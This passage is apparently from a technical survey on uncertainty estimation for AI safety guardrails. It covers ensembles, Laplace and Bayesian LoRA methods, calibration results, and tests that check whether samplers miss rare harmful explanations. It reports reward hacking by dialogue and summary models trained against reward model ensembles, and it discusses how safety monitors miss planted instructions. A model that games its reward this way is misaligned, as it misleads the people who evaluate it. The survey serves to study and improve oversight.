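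Reward hacking persisted even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. After training against the ensemble, a dialogue model wrote roughly half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human data. Summaries from one model doubled in length, while another model, trained to be factual, wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Every ensemble member gave these changed outputs high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the outputs into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and they warn that epinets may fail in the same way.

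Their conclusions are less optimistic than those of Coste and colleagues, who used artificial labels. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models detected less reward hacking than a separate language model did, so an auditor should not test an ensemble with a model trained on the same data.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) had already found signs of this problem in an ensemble whose members shared a pretrained model but started from different final layers. Their average prediction was well calibrated, but their disagreement was only weakly correlated with error. Using that disagreement to choose which comparisons to label next worked no better than choosing at random.

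*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when reward models share a bias, optimizing against an ensemble of them converges, as the ensemble grows, to the policy that is best under their biased average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers rewards where an ensemble and human raters disagree, but explicitly assumes that measured uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. That assumption fails when all the models make the same mistake. For example, if all five guards miss planted instructions, the worst-case score is as wrong as the average.

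### Whether one larger model would do as well

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a larger single network can replace an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four small image classifiers with one wider network of nearly equal accuracy. The ensemble and the wider network improved on a single small network for mostly the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a shifted set.

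They also tested whether disagreement between the networks gives extra warning of unfamiliar inputs. The networks disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but each network was also less certain about them. Among images with the same average uncertainty per network, the networks disagreed almost equally on familiar and unfamiliar ones. Each network's own uncertainty therefore already provided much of the warning.

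Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in a network did not improve calibration under medium or strong distortion, so size alone does not guarantee the same benefit. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that a single network that matches an ensemble can be hard to train. A larger guard would still need a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found some evidence that disagreement adds information in language models. Among the larger public models they tested, disagreement was a better predictor than a model's own entropy of the gap between that model's predictions and those of a stronger reference model. They also expect ensembles to become a better use of compute as models grow, because the benefit of enlarging a single model shrinks faster than the benefit of averaging. But so far, most of their pairs and triples had a higher loss than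 one larger model using the same compute, so the larger model is usually the better choice for a developer who only wants a more accurate harm score.

### When disagreement shrinks

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) raises a different objection, that disagreement may disappear as networks grow. The argument starts with a developer who divides many guards into groups and averages the scores in each group. The total disagreement then splits into disagreement between groups and disagreement within them. Larger groups have more similar averages, so the disagreement between groups shrinks toward zero as the groups grow. The five guards' scores range from 0.01 to 0.10, but with the same spread, averages of 20 guards would typically differ from the mean of 0.032 by only about 0.008.

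Kirsch suggests that a large network may behave like such a group by averaging over many internal predictors. In tests on handwritten digits, ten networks disagreed less as they became wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same. They also disagreed less on unfamiliar images. Kirsch then extracted ten different subnetworks from one wide network, and they disagreed about as much as ten separately trained networks. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, and the same approach gave mixed results on large image models.

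Less disagreement is welcome if errors shrink too, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find that they do, at least on average. In the public model families they studied, a tenfold increase in size reduces the spread by about 24 to 37 percent and the invisible loss by about 42 to 53 percent. The total therefore shrinks, and the ensemble reveals a larger share of what remains. That share depends on their estimate of $E$, which nobody knows exactly, and an average over ordinary text may hide a rare blind spot.

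An operator who upgrades to larger guards should reset the disagreement threshold. Otherwise the new ensemble will refer fewer cases to people, even if it makes just as many mistakes. The ranking of cases by disagreement may remain more reliable than the raw values. In Kirsch's experiment with digits, wider networks disagreed less but were slightly better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images.

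### Ensembles of guard models

No published work appears to test a seed or LoRA ensemble built from a single guard model. The closest examples combine different systems. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades answers with an ensemble of evaluators. Candidates for the ensemble included guard models such as LlamaGuard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, along with general language models. The members of such a mixture should share fewer errors than five copies of one guard, but they may also disagree because their makers define harm differently.

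*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) addresses that difficulty in content moderation, where several AI agents judge each post and explain their decisions. Their disagreement may come from conflicting values, missing context or the wording of the prompt, and more training would not resolve all of these. The method therefore uses both the agents' votes and the structure of their explanations to decide which posts to escalate.

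Defenses that use different methods can share a weakness. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines a stack of seven defenses, including an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two classifiers that read the language model's internal states, and a system prompt that encourages refusal. All seven protect the same language model, whose safety behavior depends heavily on the first few tokens of its answer.

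Developers could run the missing test with existing models. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained checkpoints, so a team could fine-tune them on harm labels, leave one kind of attack out of the training data, and measure whether the resulting guard models disagree on that attack.

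## Laplace and other local approximations around one trained model

A Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty about a guard's weights $\theta$ from a single training run. It fits a Gaussian over the weights by measuring how steeply the loss rises around their trained values. The more steeply the loss rises as a weight changes, the more tightly the data constrain that weight. Like an ensemble, the Gaussian represents uncertainty about the predictor, not about the explanation $z$.

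### From a loss to a Gaussian

Training with cross-entropy and weight decay minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\log p(D \mid \theta) - \log p(\theta)$$

where the weight decay acts as a Gaussian prior $p(\theta)$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)}$. At the trained weights $\theta^*$ the gradient of $L$ is zero, so a second-order expansion has no linear term:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta^*)$$

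Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at $\theta^*$. Putting this expansion into $e^{-L(\theta)}$ gives a Gaussian with mean $\theta^*$ and covariance $\Sigma = H^{-1}$.

A developer can compute the Laplace approximation after training without changing the weights. The same expansion gives an estimate of $p(D)$, which can be maximized to choose the width of the prior without a validation set. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of $L$, but *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) notes that in practice researchers commonly use the pretrained weights as they are.

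### Making the curvature computable

A LoRA adapter with 6 million weights has a Hessian of $3.6 \times 10^{13}$ entries, which would fill about 144 terabytes. The exact Hessian can also have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply negative variances. The *generalized Gauss-Newton* matrix avoids this second problem. For a guard that outputs one harm logit, it gives

$$H \approx \lambda I + \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\, g_n g_n^\top$$

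where $p_n$ is the harm probability for training case $n$, $g_n$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights, and $\lambda$ is one over the prior variance.

*Kronecker factors* reduce the size of the matrix. Each layer gets its own block, approximated by combining a small matrix for the layer's inputs with another for the gradients at its outputs. A LoRA matrix of 8 by 4,096 weights has a block of more than a billion entries, but the two factors have about 17 million in total. The version that needs the least computation treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain and keeps the rest fixed.

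Prediction needs one more step. The obvious method is to draw weights from the Gaussian and run the network with them, but this can fit even the training data badly. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) explains the usual remedy. The Gauss-Newton matrix already treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, so predictions should do the same. Under this *linearized predictive*, the logit for a new case $x$ is Gaussian, with the trained network's logit as its mean and variance

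$$v(x) = g(x)^\top\, \Sigma\, g(x)$$

The variance is large when the output for $x$ depends on combinations of weights that the training data constrained only weakly, so the method can flag an unfamiliar case. Changing how the network is parameterized can also change the variance, even if every output stays the same.

### One weight and 75 copies

Suppose a guard has a single weight $\theta$, the log-odds that a database copy is harmful, and that 1 of 75 past copies was harmful. With a flat prior, $L(\theta) = 75\ln(1+e^\theta) - \theta$. The derivative is zero where the harm probability is $1/75$, so $\theta^* = -4.30$. The second derivative there is $75 \times \frac{1}{75} \times \frac{74}{75} = 0.987$, so the variance is $1/0.987$, or about 1.01.

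Averaging the harm probability over this Gaussian gives 0.021. An operator whose break-even point is 0.02 would allow the copy if they used the trained guard's estimate, but block it if they used this average. The next table shows what happens as the variance grows, for this copy and for a second action that the trained guard scores at 0.95.

| Variance of the logit | Database copy | Second action |
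|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

The values in both columns move towards one half, which makes the guard more cautious when the estimate is low and less cautious when it is high. An operator who especially wants to avoid false alarms, and so blocks only above 0.9, would stop the second action at a variance of 1 but allow it at a variance of 4. With a threshold of 0.5, which some guards use, averaging never changes a decision, because the Gaussian's symmetry keeps the average on the same side of one half as the original estimate.

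Even the extra caution about the database copy comes from the approximation. Under a flat prior on the log-odds, the exact posterior for the harm probability is a beta distribution with mean $1/75$, so the correct average is still 0.013. The exact posterior for $\theta$ has a longer tail towards low risk, which a symmetric Gaussian can't reproduce. The tail is longer on that side because 74 harmless copies are strong evidence against a high harm rate, while one harmful copy is only weak evidence against a low one.

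### Early results on images and comments

The Laplace approximation dates from the 18th century, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in the early 1990s. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) set out to revive it with a software library and a broad set of tests. They recommended the last-layer version with Kronecker factors, because applying the approximation to all the weights of a trained network usually led to underfitting. The last-layer version needed almost no more computing time than an ordinary network, while ensembles and other Bayesian methods took two to five times as long.

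A standard network trained on small photographs had an average confidence of 76 percent on images unlike those in its training data. The recommended Laplace version lowered this to 69 percent, a variant with a fuller covariance to 56 percent, and an ensemble to 65 percent. However, Laplace hardly improved detection of unfamiliar images. The chance of ranking an unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a familiar one was 92.1 percent for the standard network, 92.2 and 92.4 percent for the two Laplace versions, and 94.0 percent for the ensemble. An operator who refers the most uncertain cases to a person depends on this ranking.

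In another test, close to a guardrail's task, Daxberger and colleagues applied last-layer Laplace to a small language model that labels online comments as toxic, and tested it across demographic groups. On this and four other realistic datasets, Laplace was much better calibrated than the standard network and about as well calibrated as ensembles and temperature scaling.

### Laplace-LoRA

In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) extended the method to language models by treating only the LoRA weights as uncertain. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on six sets of common-sense questions, using a rank-8 adapter with about 6 million weights, and applied the Laplace approximation after training. To save memory, they replaced the larger Kronecker factor with a low-rank approximation. The table gives the ECE on five of the six sets.

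| Method | Winogrande, small | Winogrande, medium | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.312 | 0.230 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.040 |
| Three LoRA adapters | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.035 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.228 | 0.226 | 0.116 | 0.158 | 0.040 |
| Laplace, all adapter weights | 0.021 | 0.074 | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.021 |

Accuracy hardly changed. On the small Winogrande set, for instance, it was 67.4 percent with standard fine-tuning, 68.0 with the ensemble and 67.3 with full Laplace. Last-layer Laplace, the best choice for images, had little effect on several of these tasks.

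Part of the gain over standard fine-tuning comes from correcting overconfidence, which temperature scaling can also do. When Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data for tuning, the average ECE over the six tasks was 0.064 with temperature scaling and 0.048 with Laplace, which was better on five of the six.

Laplace kept its advantage on unfamiliar subjects. After fine-tuning on elementary science questions, the standard model had an ECE of 0.342 on health questions and 0.352 on law. The ensemble reached 0.310 and 0.327, and Laplace 0.179 and 0.247. But an ECE of 0.247 on law, where the model answered only 37 percent of questions correctly, is still far too large for its confidence to be read as a probability.

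### When the Gaussian is too wide

Later tests did not reliably reproduce the improvement. *BLoB* (2024) reimplemented Laplace-LoRA on the same base model. Laplace-LoRA's ECE was 0.042 on the small Winogrande set, much better than the 0.285 of an ensemble of three. But on ARC-Easy its ECE was 0.333, where Yang and colleagues had measured 0.054, and accuracy fell to 80 percent.

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. On ARC-Easy, the ECE of Laplace-LoRA rose with Qwen3 model size, from 0.050 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.351 at 8 billion and 0.408 at 14 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 96.3 percent of the questions correctly. Confidence cannot exceed 100 percent, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.037 of that model's ECE. The rest is underconfidence, so the model's average confidence must have been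 between 61 and 69 percent.

A possible reason is that a strong model gets little curvature from training data it fits well, so the width of the Gaussian depends mostly on the prior. In the curvature formula, a training case that the model predicts with probability 0.5 has weight 0.25, but one that it predicts with probability 0.999 has weight 0.001. Samplawski and colleagues took their settings from the original implementations, so a better-tuned prior might have done better. But the prior is hard to tune in detail. The standard Laplace-LoRA prior has one width for all adapters, and *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) also keeps a single width, because estimating a separate width for each adapter is too noisy on datasets of the usual size.

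If the Gaussian is too wide, a guardrail will block too many actions. Suppose a guard blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.02. If it were only 65 percent confident, on average, that harmless actions were harmless, it would block nearly all of them, and an operator would soon raise the threshold or switch the guard off.

### Learning the width during fine-tuning

Several methods also place a Gaussian over the adapter weights but set its width in other ways. *BLoB* learns a mean and variance for each weight in one of the two LoRA matrices by maximizing the ELBO, which minimizes reverse KL over the weights. ScalaBL, from *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), learns a Gaussian over only as many numbers as the adapter's rank, typically eight per matrix, and projects samples from it into the full weight space.

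*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a trained adapter, as Laplace does. It adds noise to the adapter's weights and searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance. The result is a Gaussian over the weights, with one scale for the whole adapter.

The next table compares these methods on Qwen3-8B, using the ECE that Samplawski and colleagues measured. The Winogrande set had 640 training examples.

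| Method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Winogrande, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.056 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.126 |
| Ten LoRA adapters | 0.023 | 0.065 | 0.057 | 0.198 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.351 | 0.429 | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| BLoB | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.108 |
| ScalaBL | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.125 |
| Training-free | 0.018 | 0.065 | 0.041 | 0.199 |

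BLoB and ScalaBL beat the ensemble of ten adapters on every task, but temperature scaling came close to them. With 10,234 Winogrande examples instead of 640, standard fine-tuning reached 0.053 and BLoB 0.035. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling is simpler for a developer who only wants calibrated probabilities, and that Bayesian adapters help most when fine-tuning data are scarce and the base model knows little about the task. Those conditions are more typical of new kinds of attack than of ordinary harmful content.

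The methods also differ in memory use and speed. BLoB, ScalaBL and the training-free method need no more peak memory than one adapter but run the whole model once for each of ten samples. Laplace-LoRA needs no repeated passes, but it made predictions more slowly than a model with standard fine-tuning, and its memory use grew steeply with model size. Yang and colleagues had reported only 1 to 5 percent extra memory, but they measured memory while fine-tuning and fitting the Gaussian, not during prediction.

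*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) replaces the usual optimizer with one that learns a variance for each weight with little overhead, and reports better accuracy and calibration than Laplace-LoRA and BLoB. An earlier version, *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (2024), found that averaging samples improved calibration on most datasets but slightly lowered accuracy. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.129 on health questions and 0.165 on law, compared with 0.179 and 0.247 for Laplace-LoRA. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), Zhang, Ren and colleagues randomly switch off whole ranks of the adapter instead of adding Gaussian noise to its weights.

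### Reward models with error bars

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) tested how an uncertainty estimate behaves when something optimizes against it, which multiple-choice questions don't show. The test was an answer-selection experiment like that of Coste and colleagues, with a 70-million-parameter reward model. Laplace-LoRA supplied a variance $\Lambda$ for each reward $r$, and the researchers ranked answers by $r - k\sqrt{\Lambda}$ or $r - k\Lambda$, where $k$ sets the strength of the penalty.

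When the plain reward model was used to select from very many answers, true quality began to fall. Both penalties reduced this effect, the variance penalty perhaps slightly more. Applying Laplace to each ensemble member also improved on the ensemble alone. The paper's conclusion extends the benefit to reinforcement learning, but its reported experiments cover only answer selection.

To combine the two methods, the researchers took the variance of the average reward to be $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \Lambda_i$, which assumes that the members' errors are independent. The average of five members with a variance of 1 each then has a standard deviation of 0.45 whether their scores agree or differ widely, so the penalty ignores the useful information in their disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models share many errors, so the penalty is probably also too small.

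More recent designs move away from Gaussians over adapter weights. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward itself as uncertain and infers it from a few demonstrations.

### Safety classifiers and probes

The toxicity classifier in *Laplace Redux* may be the published model most similar to a Laplace guard model. The method would be easier to try on an *activation probe*, a small classifier whose input is a language model's internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how developers have turned probes into safety monitors that often detect problems earlier and with less compute than text classifiers. The refinements it lists, such as attention mechanisms and moving averages, are not Bayesian.

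A linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 weights, so its full Hessian takes about 67 megabytes and can be stored without Kronecker factors. Its logit is linear in the weights, so linearization introduces no error. The remaining approximation is the Gaussian, which matters when harmful examples are rare, as the 75 copies showed.

### What lies outside the Gaussian

A Gaussian around one solution gives almost no weight to a distant solution, however well it fits the data. Ten standard deviations from the center, the Gaussian's density is $e^{-50}$ of its peak, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. In the one-weight example, a guard that scored the copy at 0.95 would lie 7.2 standard deviations from the trained guard, and the Gaussian gives a score of 0.95 or higher a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion. A large enough ensemble would include such a guard if some training runs produced one, but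 in practice sampling from this Gaussian never would.

The method also helps little when the trained model does not account for the relevant explanation. Under the linearized predictive, $v(x)$ depends on how the logit responds to small changes in the weights. If the logs of a theft produce nearly the same activations and gradients as those of a backup, the two cases get nearly the same variance, which is small because the training data contains thousands of backups. Last-layer Laplace is the most limited version because, like an epinet, it depends on fixed features.

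Developers can place a Gaussian around each member of an ensemble, as the reward-model experiment did, but this requires several training runs. Defenders of a single Gaussian argue that one region of weight space may be enough. Daxberger and colleagues cite a conjecture that even one region contains many different predictors, because the relationship between weights and outputs is so complex. This argument seems stronger for fine-tuning, where every run starts from the same pretrained weights and changes only a small adapter.

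The adapter results partly support this reply. BLoB and ScalaBL were better calibrated than ten separately trained adapters, so on those tasks a well-chosen width improved calibration more than extra starting points did. But all ten adapters shared one pretrained model, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that such adapters show only a small part of the disagreement found between independently trained models. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about solutions that a different pretraining run would reach. For image classifiers trained from scratch, the ensemble detected unfamiliar inputs better than Laplace did.

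Calibration is also too easy a test, since temperature scaling does well on it. Samplawski and colleagues included a harder test, in which each method chose which graphs of mathematical functions to have labeled next. The sampling methods picked the graphs on which their samples disagreed most. ScalaBL did especially well, and the training-free method and the ensemble were also strong, so disagreement within one region can identify informative cases about as well as disagreement between separate runs. Laplace did worse, which the researchers attribute to poor curvature estimates from very small training sets. A developer with only a few dozen examples of a new attack would have the same problem.

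## Checking whether a method has missed a plausible explanation

A guardrail can miss the theft explanation because it drew too few samples, or because its sampler almost never proposes theft. A short run looks the same in both cases, but drawing more samples solves only the first problem.

### How many samples are enough

If theft has a posterior probability of 2 percent, there is about a 90 percent chance ($0.98^5$) that five draws from the exact posterior include no theft. It takes 149 draws to have a 95 percent chance of seeing theft at least once. The table compares an exact sampler with one that gives theft a probability of one in a million.

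| Draws | Chance of no theft, exact sampler | Chance of no theft, collapsed sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 99.9995% |
| 149 | 4.9% | 99.985% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 99.97% |
| 3 million | practically 0 | 5% |

Small samples distort decisions even when the sampler is perfect. With five exact draws, the average harm probability falls below the break-even point of 0.02 unless the draws include a theft or at least two software tests. The guardrail would therefore allow the database copy about 85 percent of the time, although it should block the copy because the correct average is 0.032.

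Estimating how often an explanation occurs takes more draws than seeing it once. To estimate theft's 2 percent share with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, a guardrail needs about 1,225 draws. If it can also score explanations, it can avoid most of these draws by listing the distinct explanations it has seen and weighting them by their scores. It then needs to draw theft only once, provided it recognizes different wordings of the same explanation.

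### Why a sampler's own samples are not enough

A run of 149 draws without theft is about 20 times as likely from the collapsed sampler as from the exact one. But an auditor can use this fact only after learning from another source that theft should have a probability of 2 percent. Otherwise, 149 draws of backups and tests look correct.

Standard diagnostics have the same weakness. The *effective sample size* estimates how many exact draws a set of samples is worth, using each sample's score divided by its probability under the sampler. For the collapsed sampler, this ratio is 0.98 for both backup and test. Because the ratios are equal, the measured effective sample size is 100 percent of the number of samples drawn, which would indicate perfect sampling. The true figure, which includes the huge ratio for theft, is 0.25 percent.

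Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond ELBOs*, explain that measures averaged over the model's own samples, including the ELBO, are insensitive to missed modes. They recommend adding the *evidence upper bound*, or EUBO, which averages over the true posterior $p$:

$$\text{EUBO} = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log \frac{R(z)}{q(z)}\right] = \log Z + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $R$ is the score, $Z$ is its total and $q$ is the sampler's distribution. $\log Z$ is always at least the ELBO and at most the EUBO. For the collapsed sampler, $\log Z$ is 0, the ELBO is −0.020 and the EUBO is 0.178.

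The gap can be much larger when the target has many modes. In *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GFlowNets on two artificial targets, one with 25 modes in two dimensions and one with many modes in 32 dimensions.

| Source of training paths | ELBO, 25 modes | EUBO, 25 modes | ELBO, 32 dimensions | EUBO, 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own samples | −1.11 | 18.3 | 161.0 | 427.9 |
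| Added random noise | −1.06 | 15.1 | 161.1 | 355.8 |
| Replay of high-scoring samples | −0.75 | 12.1 | 161.1 | 379.6 |
| Replay of high-loss samples | −0.28 | 1.8 | 161.5 | 210.4 |
| Teacher network | −0.14 | 0.12 | 163.5 | 165.8 |
| True value of $\log Z$ | 0 | 0 | 164.7 | 164.7 |

A sampler that reproduces a third of the probability perfectly and ignores the rest would have an ELBO only 1.1 nats too low. In 32 dimensions, training on the sampler's own paths left the ELBO less than 4 nats from the true value but the EUBO 263 nats away, so a developer who checked only the ELBO would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

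### What each test needs

All the tests below bring in information from outside the sampler. They differ in where it comes from, which determines what they can miss.

| Test | Outside information | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an exact posterior | A full list of scored explanations | Failures that appear only in larger problems |
| Simulation-based calibration | A simulator that also supplies the true explanation | Explanations the simulator leaves out, and a sampler that ignores the evidence |
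| TARP coverage test | A simulator and a measure of distance between explanations | Explanations the simulator leaves out, and differences the distance measure ignores |
| Evidence upper bound | Samples from the true posterior | Modes absent from those samples |
| Planted explanations | Staged cases whose cause the tester knows | Explanations nobody thought to stage |

### Comparing probabilities directly

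An auditor who can list every explanation can compare the two distributions directly using the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. This distance is 0.02 for the collapsed sampler. Listing every explanation soon becomes impossible, as with the causal graphs of ten variables, so *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) compares small subsets instead. The method restricts both the sampler's probabilities and the scores to a random subset, rescales each to add up to 1, and measures the distance between them. The average distance over many subsets is called *flow consistency in sub-graphs* (FCS).

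On two tasks where da Silva and colleagues could also compute the full distance, FCS had rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90 with it and ran up to a thousand times faster. Its mathematical guarantee requires every possible subset to have some chance of being selected. In practice, they take subsets from batches of objects that a fixed policy generates, and these batches may leave out a rare explanation. For the collapsed sampler, a subset containing only backup and test gives a distance of zero, while one containing backup and theft gives 0.022. If the policy never generates theft, FCS will also be zero.

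An auditor can choose the subset deliberately. A sampler that writes text from left to right has only one path to each text, so the auditor can compute its probability for any explanation, even one it hasn't produced. For the database copy, theft should be about 1/45 as probable as a backup, but the collapsed sampler makes it less than 1/900,000 as probable. This check takes a few passes through the network and needs only the score and one handwritten explanation. The auditor should try several wordings, since the sampler may assign a low probability to a particular phrase without having lost the whole mode.

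### Simulated cases with known explanations

*Simulation-based calibration*, which Talts and colleagues proposed in 2018, tests a sampler without needing a list of explanations. The tester draws an explanation from the prior, simulates logs from it, and gives the logs to the sampler, which returns, say, 99 explanations. The tester then ranks these and the true explanation by some number, such as the probability of harm if the explanation is true, and breaks ties at random. If the sampler is exact, the true explanation is one more draw from the same posterior, so it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks.

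In 1,000 simulated cases with logs like those of the database copy, the true explanation should rank highest about 10 times. If the sampler never proposes theft, the true explanation ranks highest in all 20 theft cases, and the total rises to about 30. The total normally varies by only about 3 from run to run, so the failure is obvious. With 100 cases, the total would be about 3 instead of 1, a difference that could easily be chance.

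Each such test looks at one number at a time. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) is about testing whole posteriors in many dimensions. It also describes a weakness of an older test, which checks how often the truth falls within the smallest region that holds a given share of the posterior. A sampler that ignores the evidence and always returns the prior passes this test perfectly, because the true explanations come from the same prior. Rank tests share this weakness. A guardrail that answered "90 percent backup, 8 percent test, 2 percent theft" to every set of logs could pass, even though it would be useless for spotting attacks.

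Their method, *tests of accuracy with random points* (TARP), adds a reference point. For each simulated case, the tester picks a reference $r$ and counts the samples $z_j$ that are closer to it than the true explanation $z^*$ is. *Noise-Aware Differentially Private Variational Inference* (2024), which applies TARP to inference under privacy protection, gives the count as

$$f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[d(z_j, r) < d(z^*, r)\big]$$

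where $d$ is a distance and $N$ is the number of samples. For an exact sampler, $f$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, for the same reason that the ranks are uniform. A coverage curve plots how often $f$ falls below each level.

For the test to work, the ball must be centered on the reference point, with the truth on its edge. *Simulation based inference of the ionization history from the 2D 21 cm power spectrum* (2025), a cosmology paper, instead describes a ball centered on the truth. With that setup, even an exact sampler can fail, because a distant reference makes the ball large enough to contain every sample. The reference must also depend on the logs. If the tester picks it without regard to them, a sampler that only draws from the prior still passes, since the truth and the samples are then interchangeable draws from the prior.

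Lemos and colleagues prove that if coverage is correct for every way of choosing the reference, the sampler's posterior is exact. Their proof assumes continuous quantities and a sampler that gives some probability to everything the posterior allows. A sampler that gives theft zero probability violates the second assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover the failure that matters most here. The test can still detect this failure, but only if the distance measure separates theft from backup. Written explanations have no natural distance measure. If a language model's numerical representations of "a backup by the company" and "a backup that an attacker ordered" are close together, the missing theft will barely affect $f$.

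Summaries can hide a rare failure as well. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) reduces the TARP curve to its average distance from the ideal line. Suppose theft is the true explanation in 2 percent of cases, the sampler always misses it, and it is the nearest and the farthest explanation equally often. The average distance is then 0.005. With about 2,000 test cases, roughly the number in the cosmology paper, a perfect sampler would score about 0.007 by chance, so the failure would be hard to distinguish from chance. The tester should therefore examine the simulated thefts separately, because almost every $f$ among them would be 0 or 1.

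The tester can use the same simulations to estimate an evidence upper bound. Each simulated explanation is an exact draw from the posterior for the logs it produced, so the tester can average $\log p(x,z) - \log q(z \mid x)$ over the simulated pairs. Only the second term is needed to compare two samplers. Blessing and colleagues also propose *entropic mode coverage*, which uses a list of known modes and is highest when samples reach them all equally often. A guardrail would need their variant for unequal modes, because equal shares would greatly overstate the probability of theft.

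### Planting the answer

In a staged test, one team secretly plants malicious instructions in an agent's emails or files, and another runs the guardrail without knowing which cases are affected. The first team knows the true explanation for each case without needing a simulator to produce realistic logs. If the guardrail lists theft as a possible explanation in all of 59 planted thefts, the testers can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of similar cases. Lowering that limit to 1 percent requires 299 planted thefts with no misses.

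Even when testers have planted a theft, the correct posterior probability of theft may be below 1, because the logs may look almost exactly like those of a backup. A fair test is to check whether theft appears at least once in enough draws. If its posterior probability is 2 percent, an exact sampler would miss it in all 300 draws in only about 1 of 430 tests. The staged attacks should also include kinds that the developer left out of training, since a sampler can learn the testers' habits as easily as those of a real attacker.

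### GFlowNets that stay near the first mode

Plain GFlowNet training can fail on very simple problems. Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, built a chain of 100 states in which the sampler can only advance or stop. The first and last states have scores of 101, and all the others have scores of 1. The correct policy stops at the first state only a third of the time. An untrained policy that advances half the time would reach the last state about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, and training soon makes it stop at the first state more often, so the last state becomes even harder to reach. Plain training first reached the last state after about 190,000 paths and had not converged after 200,000. Tempering and occasional random moves did not solve the problem.

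*Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) explains why random moves help so little once a sampler has nearly collapsed. The usual method mixes the sampler's policy with a uniform one, but both policies may give a distant mode negligible probability.

Several remedies therefore train a second network to find paths for the first. Kim and colleagues call the second network the Teacher and the first the Student. The Teacher's reward is high for objects on which the Student has a high trajectory balance loss, and this loss gets twenty times the weight when the Student samples the object too rarely. The reward also increases with the object's score. Unlike a replay buffer, the Teacher can generalize to unvisited modes.

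The tests used grids where a sampler starts in a corner and moves outward until it stops. The best cells lie in separate patches surrounded by cells that score close to zero, and a large central region with a moderate score acts as a decoy. Each of the best cells counts as a "mode", so a two-dimensional grid has hundreds of modes in only four patches.

| Training paths | Best cells found, 128 × 128 | Error | Best cells found, 256 × 256 | Error | Best cells found, 4D grid of side 32 | Error |
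|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own samples | 645 | 2.20 | 734 | 1.74 | 17 | 1.635 |
| Random moves | 555 | 3.59 | 673 | 1.75 | 24 | 1.634 |
| Replay of high-scoring samples | 676 | 4.54 | 2,165 | 1.55 | 120 | 1.648 |
| Replay of high-loss samples | 669 | 4.88 | 2,055 | 1.71 | 47 | 1.639 |
| Teacher | 676 | 2.13 | 2,453 | 0.94 | 247 | 1.634 |

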